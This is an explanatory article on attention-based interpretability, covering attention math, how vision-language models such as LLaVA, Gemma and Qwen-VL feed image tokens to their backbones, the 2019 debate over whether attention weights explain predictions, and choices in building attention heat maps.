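# Attention-based interpretability in text-only and vision-language transformers

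## How attention works and how images enter a transformer

Attention-based interpretability is a group of methods for finding which parts of its input a transformer used to produce an output. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It treats its input as a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces, and at many points in the computation it gives each token a set of weights over the tokens in the sequence. These attention weights are easy to extract and make attractive heat maps over a sentence or image, so researchers use them as clues to which parts of the input mattered for the output, though they have disputed for years how well the weights support that interpretation.

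Attention is harder to interpret in vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. Most VLMs convert an image into hundreds or thousands of extra tokens and pass these to a language model together with the user's text. The software returns attention weights in the same format as for a text-only model, but most of the tokens now come from the image. In several recent models, many layers cover only part of the input or have no attention weights at all. An analyst needs to know these details about a model before drawing attention maps.

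### One attention head

A text-only model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update to every token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum at one token's position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream at that position.

A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately. Only the attention heads let tokens interact, as Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*. In a model that receives the image as tokens, any image information that affects the answer must therefore pass through attention in at least one layer.

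The heads of a layer work in parallel. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The match between one token's query and another token's key sets a weight, and the value is the content that the weight multiplies. With token $i$ supplying the query and token $j$ the key, the attention weight is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{u=1}^{n} \exp(s_{iu})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}$$

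and the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens and $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$ keeps the scores $s_{ij}$ in a workable range. The mask $M_{ij}$ is 0 where token $i$ may attend to token $j$ and minus infinity where it may not, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. The layer passes the outputs of its heads through another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a score depends on the distance between tokens as well as their content.

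Suppose a token may attend to three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function takes the exponential of each score, giving about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum to get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising all three scores by 5 would not change the weights, because they depend only on the differences between scores. The weights of one query always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing, and a token's weight can fall simply because another token's score rose. Some models relax this rule. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 to the denominator, which lets the total drop below 1 when no key scores high.

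For $n$ tokens, each head produces an $n \times n$ matrix of attention weights. Row $i$ contains the weights for query $i$, and column $j$ contains the weights that key $j$ receives. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM used in many attention studies, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a single pass over a prompt produces 1,024 matrices.

Language models learn to predict the next token, so they must not have access to it during training. A causal mask enforces this by setting $M_{ij}$ to minus infinity for every $j$ greater than $i$, which makes every attention weight above the diagonal zero. The first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of 1, while the last can attend to the whole prompt. Early tokens appear as keys for far more queries than late ones do, so the mask alone skews plain column averages toward early tokens.

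### One picture and one question in LLaVA

Given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", LLaVA-1.5 first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels. A vision encoder, which is also a transformer, then divides it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder has no causal mask, so each patch can exchange information with all the others. The encoder outputs one vector per patch.

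The language model inside the VLM is called the backbone. A small network called the projector converts each of these vectors separately into an image token of the right size and format for the backbone. Kang and colleagues write the backbone's input as one sequence, with the image tokens followed by the $L$ text tokens. But LLaVA-1.5's usual prompt has some fixed introductory text before the image, so slicing the first 576 columns out of a matrix gives the wrong ones. The image's start position has to come from the processed prompt.

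From here on, the backbone processes image and text tokens in the same way. At the last position of the prompt, its final layer predicts the first word of the answer. To see how that position relates to the image, Kang and colleagues take the last text token's attention weights in one head, keep only those on the image tokens, and reshape them into a square grid. For the bus question, this gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 weights, which an analyst can enlarge and lay over the photograph. Each of the 1,024 heads produces its own grid, and the grids often look very different.

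There are thus two separate sets of attention matrices to read, one in the vision encoder and one in the backbone. LLaVA's projector has no attention. The encoder's matrices relate image patches to each other and don't depend on the question, because the encoder never receives it. The backbone's matrices relate all the tokens of the prompt to each other. When the model writes its answer, each new token adds one row to every backbone matrix, with weights over the image, the question and the answer so far.

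Fast attention software computes the outputs $o_i$ without storing the full matrix of attention weights, so an analyst has to switch to a slower implementation or recompute them from the queries and keys. For a LLaVA prompt with 576 image tokens and 117 text tokens, all the matrices together hold about 490 million numbers, nearly half of them zeros above the diagonal.

### What the order of tokens rules out

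In this layout the image comes before the question, and the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Question tokens can therefore attend to image tokens, but not the reverse. The part of the attention matrix where image tokens are the queries and question tokens are the keys is zero in every head of every layer. The mask produces these zeros regardless of what the model has learned, so they are not evidence that the model makes little use of the text.

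When the image comes before the question, the image tokens also carry the same vectors through the backbone for every question about the same photograph. If someone asks about the bus and then about the weather, all differences between the two runs start in the rows of the question. If the question comes first, image tokens can attend to the question, but question tokens can't attend to the image. The answer's tokens can attend to both in either order. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* recommends placing images before text for Gemma 4, a family of open models.

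Gemma 3, the previous generation, masks images differently. It lets all the tokens of one image attend to each other in both directions and keeps the causal mask everywhere else, as Gu and colleagues describe. Google's *Gemma explained* also describes two-way attention as limited to image inputs. With this mask, the image-to-image block of the attention matrix is full instead of triangular, so the top left corner of a picture is no longer visible to more image tokens than the bottom right corner. Image tokens still cannot attend to a question that comes after the image.

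Mask settings can also differ within a model family. The configuration of Gemma 4 31B enables two-way attention for images, but that of a smaller Gemma 4 model does not. One published implementation applies this two-way attention only in some layers. Identifying a model's mask therefore requires checking its configuration and code rather than relying on the family name.

T5Gemma 2 has a separate encoder, which processes the image and prompt together without a causal mask, and a decoder, which generates the answer. Image tokens in the encoder can therefore attend to the question even when it follows them.

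Gu and colleagues worked with both kinds of model, and their results give some idea of how much it matters whether image tokens carry information about the question. They trained a small gate to keep or delete each image token based on its vector partway through the network. That vector can already reflect the question in T5Gemma 2, but not in Gemma 3. With 80% of the image tokens deleted, the Gemma 3 version still scored 68.8 on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, against 62.2 for their adaptation of FastV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention. So the vectors held enough information for a good choice of tokens even without any trace of the question. However, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each task, and a gate trained on thousands of chart questions can learn that labels and bar ends usually matter, so the result is weaker evidence about free-form questions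 on arbitrary photographs.

### Other ways of bringing in the image

LLaVA has the simplest design, with a fixed number of image tokens in a single sequence. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) studies image tokens that attract unusually large attention weights. It compares ten models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Gemma-4 and Pixtral families, which handle images in quite different ways.

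An older alternative keeps the image out of the text sequence. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, inserts cross-attention layers between the layers of its language model. In these layers, the text tokens supply the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. The ordinary layers therefore produce text-to-text attention matrices, while the inserted layers produce matrices with a row for each text token and a column for each image feature. The softmax in the inserted layers runs only over image features, so the weights in each row sum to 1 across the image features. The common question about LLaVA, how attention divides between image and text, therefore doesn't apply to these layers. Flamingo also condenses the image patches into a small, fixed number of vectors before the cross-attention layers. Each vector can draw on the whole image, so a column need not correspond to a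 particular location.

T5Gemma 2 is an intermediate case. Each decoder layer uses merged attention, which attends to the decoder's own earlier tokens and the encoder's final vectors under a single softmax. Image and text therefore share the same total attention weight. But the encoder has already mixed the two, so a column labeled "image" may contain a good deal of information from the question.

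Models with dynamic resolution also place image and text tokens in a single sequence, but the number of image tokens varies. The Qwen-VL models from Alibaba encode an image at roughly its own size and shape, so a large document page gets many more tokens than a thumbnail. To reduce the number of tokens, they merge neighbouring patches before the backbone. In Qwen2.5-VL, four patches of 14 by 14 pixels become one token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. The backbone's attention matrices are of the same type as LLaVA's, but their size changes with the image, and the analyst needs the height and width of the token grid to reshape a row's image entries into a map. The encoder's attention matrices cover the unmerged patches, so their columns do not correspond one to one with the backbone's.

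InternVL cuts a large image into tiles and encodes each tile separately, usually along with a reduced overview of the whole image. MiniCPM-V-4.6, a small assistant model, does the same with up to nine slices of about 448 by 448 pixels plus the overview, according to *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026). The encoder computes no attention between tiles, so tiles can be connected only in the backbone. An object may also appear twice in the sequence, once in its tile and once in the overview, in which case a map that shows only the tiles will miss part of the attention to it. An object on a tile border is split between tiles.

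Only 6 of the 24 blocks in MiniCPM-V-4.6's backbone use softmax attention. The other 18 carry a running summary forward instead of comparing pairs of tokens, so they have no matrix of the kind described above, and reading the model's attention weights leaves them unexamined.

Gemma 4 uses softmax attention throughout but restricts most layers to a sliding window: a token can attend only to the most recent 512 or 1,024 tokens, depending on the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives five such local layers for every global one, or four in the smallest model. In the 60-layer 31B model this leaves ten global layers, and Google DeepMind always makes the last layer global. An image can take up to 1,120 tokens. At that setting, even the first word after the image cannot reach all of it in a local layer, and with a window of 512 it reaches less than half. The models can also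 write out a long reasoning trace before they answer. Once a thousand or so tokens of text have followed the image, the newest rows of the local layers have no image columns left, and only the global layers can show direct attention to the picture. A low average over all layers would say little about the model's use of the image in that situation. (Windows also affect where attention sinks, tokens that draw much attention whatever the query, can form.)

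Local and global layers may also differ in what their attention reveals. Gu and colleagues tested this in T5Gemma 2, which has the same five-to-one pattern, by deleting image tokens after different layers on DocVQA, a document-reading benchmark. Two methods that rank tokens by attention did best at layer 5, a local layer, and dropped sharply at layer 6, the first global one. This is only one model on one task, but it is a reason to report local and global layers separately.

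The larger Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in their global layers, so $v_j$ in the formula comes from the key and has no projection of its own. This affects any method that combines attention weights with values. Hugging Face's *Gemma4 Unified* (2026) explains that the 12B model has no vision encoder and projects raw pixel patches directly into the backbone. Patches can therefore exchange information only in the backbone, so its attention matrices are the only ones to examine.

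### How many image tokens there are

The number of image tokens depends on the model, the image and sometimes a setting that the user chooses. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists average counts for several models on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with images that excludes those a model can answer from the text alone. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 splits an 896 by 896 pixel image into 4,096 patches and reduces these to 256 tokens, each covering 56 by 56 pixels.

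| Model | Image tokens | Text tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 576, fixed | 117 on MMMU-Pro | Wu and colleagues |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 414 on average | 93 on MMMU-Pro | Wu and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3,584 (doubtful) | 119 on MMMU-Pro | Wu and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-4B | 256, fixed | varies | *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* |
| Gemma 4 | at most 70 to 1,120, by setting | varies | Google DeepMind |
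| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 64 per 448 by 448 image | varies | *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* |

LLaVA and Kimi-VL receive between four and five image tokens for every text token on this benchmark. The listed figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B imply about thirty, but its average of 3,584 image tokens is doubtful. Wu and colleagues state that they limited images to 1,280 × 28 × 28 pixels, which allows about 1,280 tokens per image at one token per 28 × 28 pixels. Questions with several images could raise the count, but an average over images of varying size is unlikely to be exactly 3,584.0, and the same number appears in their rows for video, where the frames were much smaller. The vectors in this model's backbone also have length 3,584, so their script may have read the wrong dimension of an array. Attention per image token is the total attention to image tokens divided by this count, so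 if the true count is lower, the published per-token figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B are too low by the same factor.

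## What an attention pattern can be evidence for

Suppose the last text token in LLaVA puts most of its image attention on the patches that cover the bus, and the model answers "red". An analyst might conclude that a head moved information from the bus patches to the last position (routing), that the answer depended on that information (importance), or that the answer is probably right because the attention was on the right object (reliability). Each claim needs its own evidence, though it is easy to move from routing to reliability in a single sentence.

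Attention weights are nearly sufficient evidence for a claim about routing, because $a_{ij}$ multiplies the value $v_j$ in the head's output. If $a_{ij}$ is zero, nothing came directly from position $j$ through that head. If it is large, the head gave $v_j$ a large share of the sum, although a very short value vector contributes little even at a high weight. By the middle of the network, the vector at position $j$ contains information from other tokens as well as the original word or patch, so it is safer to claim that the head used the vector at the bus's position than that it used the bus.

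To say that an attention pattern is important is to claim that the output would have been different without it, so testing importance requires an intervention. The analyst changes the weights or the input, runs the model again and measures the change in output. Since removing almost anything has some effect, the analyst then compares this effect with that of a similar change elsewhere. Testing reliability requires a set of questions with known answers and a check that the attention statistic separates right answers from wrong ones. Either property can hold without the other. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, count an explanation as good if it correctly identifies the causes of a wrong output.

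### The 2019 experiments

The dispute over attention weights began with text classifiers much smaller than today's models. Researchers in natural language processing often printed heat maps of attention over a sentence and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier works from the weighted sum:

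$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of words, $\theta$ holds the classifier's learned parameters, and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. The model computes one attention distribution for each text, or one for each question about the text.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change to the word, and leave-one-out, which gives the effect of deleting it. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB, a set of film reviews, the mean $\tau$ between attention and gradients was 0.37. On a task that involves telling baseball posts from hockey posts, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each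 word separately, $\tau$ rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. They acknowledge that a long tail of irrelevant words can lower $\tau$, but this noise should also have lowered it for the word-by-word encoder.

They also shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times per text, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the change was tiny, even when one word had started with most of the attention. They then searched for adversarial attention, meaning weights that differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between the weights with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals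 was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial weights highlighted "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling the attention on positive cases changed the output a lot. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words indicate the diagnosis almost by themselves, so the prediction drops when the classifier gives them too little weight.

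Serrano and Smith independently tested a narrower question, whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the inputs to the attention layer itself. They took classifiers with five or ten classes, set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Without rescaling, the summed vector would shrink in a way that never happens in training. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar weights, so attention did carry some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of test documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class. This is surprising because these models typically spread their final attention over ten or fewer sentences.

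Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time until the prediction changed. Removing them in order of attention changed the prediction sooner than removing them in random order. Ordering by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each weight worked better still. In every model with an encoder that mixes context, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. The number of removals also depended heavily on how much the encoder mixed context. Models with recurrent encoders needed many removals, those with convolutional encoders, which combine a word only with its near neighbours, needed fewer, and those without an encoder needed the fewest. In models without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better.

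Attention tracks the importance of words fairly well while each vector still represents one word, but less well once the vectors contain the surrounding text. This is probably the most useful regularity in the 2019 results, and it agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders.

### Whether a trained model could produce the other pattern

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial ones. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for alternative weights separately for each text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights can produce the same number. Finding one such set does not show that any trained model would use it. Jain and Wallace had partly conceded this, noting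 that their adversarial weights might be unlikely under the trained attention layer.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. They fixed every attention weight at the uniform value, $1/n$, and retrained. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles. They remarked that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both of their news-style datasets as test cases.

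They then trained a complete second model $a$ to copy the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities, KL is a measure of how far apart the two attention distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets how hard training pushes them apart. A single set of parameters now has to produce the alternative weights for all texts. Under this constraint, moving the attention cost more in changed predictions than in Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search, so the earlier experiment had exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

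Adversaries could still be trained under the constraint. In the full results for IMDB, one reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, no worse than the original model. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.646 came with a drop in F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. A trained model can therefore produce a very different attention pattern and still classify film reviews equally well, but this is much harder for diabetes. *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) cites work by Pruthi and colleagues, who added a penalty during training that steered attention away from chosen words without loss of accuracy. A model's developer could use this to hide what the model relies on.

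In a last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the attention weights from each trained model as fixed weights in a simple network that processes each word separately.

| Dataset | Original LSTM | LSTM, uniform attention | Simple network, uniform weights | Simple network, original LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
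| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST (film sentences) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

All the numbers are F1 scores. The original LSTM's weights helped the simple network on every dataset, whereas the adversary's weights made it perform much worse than uniform weights did on both sets of film reviews. Ordinary training therefore puts attention on informative words, and the weights are not arbitrary. It is less clear that they explain the LSTM. The test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, and weights can mark words that are informative in general without showing what the LSTM relied on in a particular review. The adversary's weights may also have failed because its hidden states contain context from the whole text, while the bare words at the same positions do not.

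Tutek and Šnajder have other doubts about the trained adversary. It has to copy the original model's mistakes as well as its correct predictions, which pushes it toward the same patterns in the data and probably toward similar attention. They also argue that without knowing which words in a text are good evidence, one can't tell whether an attention pattern far from the original is a bad explanation or another good one.

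### What an unchanged output shows

Tutek and Šnajder also explain why the output of these models changes so little. The step before $\sigma$ is linear, so the classifier's score $z$ is a weighted average of scores for the individual words:

$$z = \sum_t \alpha_t \ell_t, \qquad \ell_t = \theta \cdot h_t .$$

Each $\ell_t$ is the score that the classifier would give if all the attention were on word $t$. Replacing $\alpha$ with some other distribution $\alpha'$ can then change the score by at most

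$$|z' - z| \le \mathrm{TVD}(\alpha, \alpha')\,\big(\max_t \ell_t - \min_t \ell_t\big).$$

If all the words have nearly the same score, moving attention between them barely changes the prediction. Tutek and Šnajder found roughly this in ordinary LSTMs, where even neutral words had scores close to the final prediction. On AG News, single hidden states gave the prediction an average probability of 0.887. They then added a training penalty that keeps each hidden state close to its word's vector. The average fell to 0.615, and shuffling the attention now lowered F1 by 14.6 points (on a scale of 100) instead of 3.9. Overall performance dropped slightly, from 95.9 to 95.0.

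An output can therefore stay the same after attention changes for two different reasons. The review may contain several damning phrases, any of which would be enough, so a heat map that highlights one of them is correct but incomplete. Or the recurrent encoder may have spread information about the review's sentiment across all the hidden states, so the highlighted word only marks where the classifier read it. The switch from "waste" to "was" suggests spreading, since the word "was" doesn't indicate a film's quality.

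The adversarial argument works against the claim that the attention weights themselves are important. With the hidden states held fixed, the prediction did not depend on the attention being where it was, whether or not any trained model would produce the alternative. An intervention doesn't have to be something the model would do unprompted, although a very unnatural one may cause behaviour that tells us little about normal use. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection works against the further conclusion that the original pattern was an arbitrary choice among many equally good ones, because supporting that conclusion requires a model that has learned another pattern. Their own results differ by task. The dispute doesn't affect claims about routing, because the weights did multiply the hidden states.

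### Faithful and plausible explanations

Some of the disagreement was about the word "explanation". Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, follow Jacovi and Goldberg in calling an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning behind a prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. If a medical classifier relied on the hospital's letterhead, a faithful explanation would highlight the letterhead, even though doctors would find that implausible. A heat map centred on the bus looks plausible, but that is not evidence that the answer depended on the bus. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the adversarial results do not rule out plausible explanations but should concern anyone who wants a single faithful one.

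Faithfulness is easily confused with plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder describe faithful attention as attention on the words a human reader would judge relevant to the task. This is closer to plausibility, since a model can base its predictions on words that no reader would pick.

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help their users. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, recruited 180 people without a background in computer vision and divided them into nine groups. All the groups saw bird photographs with the predictions of VGG-16, an image classifier. Five groups also saw different kinds of heat map, three saw other kinds of explanation, such as the concepts behind a prediction or the changes to a photograph that would have led to a different one, and one saw no explanation. Participants then judged which images the classifier would get right. The heat-map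 groups did not differ significantly from the group without explanations, while the groups shown concepts or hypothetical changes did better. On a scale from 0 to 9, usefulness ratings averaged between 1.5 and 2.1 for the heat maps and between 6.1 and 7.4 for the other explanations.

The title is far stronger than this experiment can support. VGG-16 is a convolutional network without attention heads, and what Akula and Zhu call attention maps came from Grad-CAM, LIME and similar methods, which estimate importance from gradients or from altered inputs. The study is therefore not evidence about attention weights. Akula and Zhu also relied on earlier work for the faithfulness of the maps instead of testing it. Still, the result is a useful warning that even a map that correctly marks the pixels behind a prediction may not help viewers guess when the model is wrong. Whether attention statistics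 can predict errors without human interpretation is a separate empirical question.

### From one attention layer to a deep transformer

Transformers also mix context, and depth probably makes the problem worse. In a preliminary experiment, Tutek and Šnajder stacked more LSTM layers under the attention layer. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Chrysostomou and Aletras placed a single attention layer on top of each of several encoders and deleted the word with the highest weight. The prediction changed in 9.3% of cases with a convolutional encoder and 8.0% with a word-by-word encoder, but in only 4.8% with BERT, a transformer. They did not examine the heads inside BERT, so this result is evidence about how BERT mixes words rather than about transformer attention. In LLaVA, mixing starts in the vision encoder, so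 the image token at the bus's position may already contain information about the rest of the street.

Attention weights also have no sign in any architecture, so a head can give a region a large weight because the region counts against the answer. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model's confidence in its answer fell, as it should if that input supported the answer. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about photographs, confidence rose in 40% of cases. Their models for this task included two early vision-language transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT. When they multiplied each weight by its gradient, which has a sign, confidence rose in only 6% of cases. The test counts only the direction of the change, so some of these rises may come from removing regions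 that hardly mattered either way.

A version of the adversarial argument also applies to a single transformer head. If a change $\delta_j$ to the weights satisfies $\sum_j \delta_j = 0$ and $\sum_j \delta_j v_j = 0$, the weights still sum to 1 and the head's output does not change. These are $d_h + 1$ equations in $n$ unknowns, so there are infinitely many solutions whenever $n$ is larger than $d_h + 1$. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, $d_h$ is 128, and a prompt with 576 image tokens and 117 text tokens has $n = 693$. Whether the model could have produced the alternative weights matters here too. With the keys fixed, a head can only reach weights that correspond to some query of 128 numbers, which rules out most of the alternatives.

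The theory was still in dispute in 2024. In *On explaining with attention matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal case against attention weights is incorrect. They isolate the effective part of the attention matrix, which they call efficient attention, and report that it has a causal role in predicting the output on language tasks that require context. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), both 2019 positions rested mainly on experiments, and neither had definitive theoretical support.

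The numbers from 2019 do not carry over to models such as LLaVA. In the 2019 classifiers, everything that reached the output passed through one weighted sum. LLaVA has 1,024 heads, so if an analyst alters one and the answer stays the same, other heads may have supplied the same information. Serrano and Smith also caution that a changed decision is too coarse a signal for tasks with many possible outputs, such as language modelling, where almost anything might change the next word. For these tasks, a change in the probability of the original answer is a better measure. Training an adversary is also much less practical. Wiegreffe and Pinter estimate that they ran about 250 training commands of 10 to 120 minutes each, nearly all on one graphics card, and repeating this would be infeasible for a model with billions of parameters.

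Standard transformers are easier to test than LSTMs in one respect, because attention heads are the only path between positions. In an LSTM, words also influence each other through the recurrence, so setting the attention weight on "waste" to zero leaves traces of the word in other hidden states. In a standard transformer, blocking all attention from text tokens to image tokens in every layer cuts the answer off from the image, and blocking it in a few layers shows whether the transfer matters there. This technique, called attention knockout, is a common causal test for VLMs. It is less conclusive in hybrid models such as MiniCPM-V-4.6, where the blocks without softmax attention can carry image content around the blocked heads.

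## Turning attention weights into a map of the input

One run of LLaVA-1.5 on the bus question produces 1,024 attention matrices, but a heat map shows only one number per image region. To make the map, an analyst has to choose which rows to read, which layers and heads to combine, and how to place the scores on the photograph. Different choices can give very different maps of the same run, so anyone who publishes a map should state the choices behind it.

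### Which query to read

A causal model predicts each token from the position just before it. If LLaVA answers with the single word "red", the model predicts that word at the last token of the prompt, which is usually part of a fixed marker that opens the assistant's turn. The attention row for "red" itself shows what the model attended to while choosing the next token, so it is easy to be off by one row. In the notation of *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026), the query at step $t$ can attend to the $S_c$ prompt tokens and the $t-1$ tokens generated so far, so the correct row has $S_c + t - 1$ visible entries.

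If the model answers "The bus is red", the last prompt token only predicts "The", and its attention may have little to do with the colour. The model predicts "red" at the token "is", so that token's attention row is the one to read.

It is also useful to map attention from the question tokens. In LLaVA, the token "bus" can attend to the image in an early layer, and the last prompt token can later get that image information from "bus". A map of the last token's attention to the image misses this indirect route. A map of the attention from "bus" shows where the information came from, but not whether the model used it in the answer.

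In longer answers, many tokens hardly depend on the image at all. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, select the ones that do by comparing each token's probability with the real image $I$ and with a fully blurred copy $\tilde I$:

$$\mathrm{LLR}_t = \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, I, Q) - \log P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, \tilde I, Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $a_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. If "red" has a probability of 0.9 with the photograph and 0.3 with the blurred copy, its log-likelihood ratio is about 1.1. If "is" has probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97, its ratio is about 0.01. In one example from Xing and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 attributes a painting to Leonardo da Vinci, and most later pieces of the name barely depend on the picture because the earlier pieces determine them. Xing and colleagues keep the tokens above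 a threshold but always drop the first token of the answer, which often sets the structure of the sentence. Since the answer is already known, one extra forward pass scores all its tokens.

The same comparison shows when a map is pointless. For a quarter of the questions in MMVP, a benchmark of images that the CLIP vision encoder fails to tell apart, blurring the image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions on which all their models clearly used the image, which left 35% of MMVP.

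Averaging the maps of all generated tokens without rescaling them gives early tokens more influence than late ones when the image's share of attention falls during generation. In *IKOD* (2025), this share fell in all eight models tested, by 26% in InstructBLIP and by 53% to 80% in the others. In the three models examined head by head, it fell in more than 91% of heads. Rescaling each map to the same total before averaging gives every token equal influence, including tokens that had little to do with the image. *ACT Now* (2026) also distinguishes heads that stay fixed on the same image regions during generation from heads that shift as the text grows. A head that gives a good map for the first token may therefore give a poor one for the tenth.

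### Which layers and heads to combine

"Raw attention" means different things in different papers. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses the term for the last layer's attention. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) averages attention over all layers, and *AnswerMap* (2026) reports the last layer and the best layer separately. A poor result for raw attention in one of these papers may not apply to the maps in another.

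Attention differs a lot between layers. *MINT* (2025) reports that the model it studied gave most of its attention to the image in the first layer, most of it to the question in the second, and almost none to the image from the third layer on. This seems to conflict with the earlier work that *ACT Now* summarises, in which middle layers add visual information and deeper ones refine the meaning. *IKOD* also found that heads in middle and deep layers attend strongly to the image at the start of generation. The models differ, but part of the conflict may be explained by the fact that *MINT* averages over the heads in each layer. If one head of 32 puts 0.4 of its attention on the bus and the others each put 0.002 there, the average is 0.014.

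Rescaling each head's image weights to sum to 1 before averaging also changes the map. Suppose one head puts 60% of its attention on the image and another puts 1%. Both influence the map equally after rescaling, whereas the map made from the original weights mostly shows the first head. Rescaling makes sense for comparing where heads attend within the image, but measuring how much attention each region received requires the original weights.

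*AnswerMap* tries every layer of the backbone on 200 examples and uses the best one for all its tests. Those examples are also among the 800 in one of the test sets, which could only favour attention. Selecting layers and heads on separate images would avoid this problem. Selecting them for each photograph, by looking for the map that best covers the bus, would almost certainly find one among the 1,024 that looks right.

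### From image tokens to pixels

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024), an interactive tool for inspecting VLMs, uses bilinear interpolation to enlarge LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid of scores to the size of the photograph. The result looks smooth, but the scores contain no detail finer than a 14 by 14 pixel patch of the resized image. Drawing each token as a plain square shows the real resolution.

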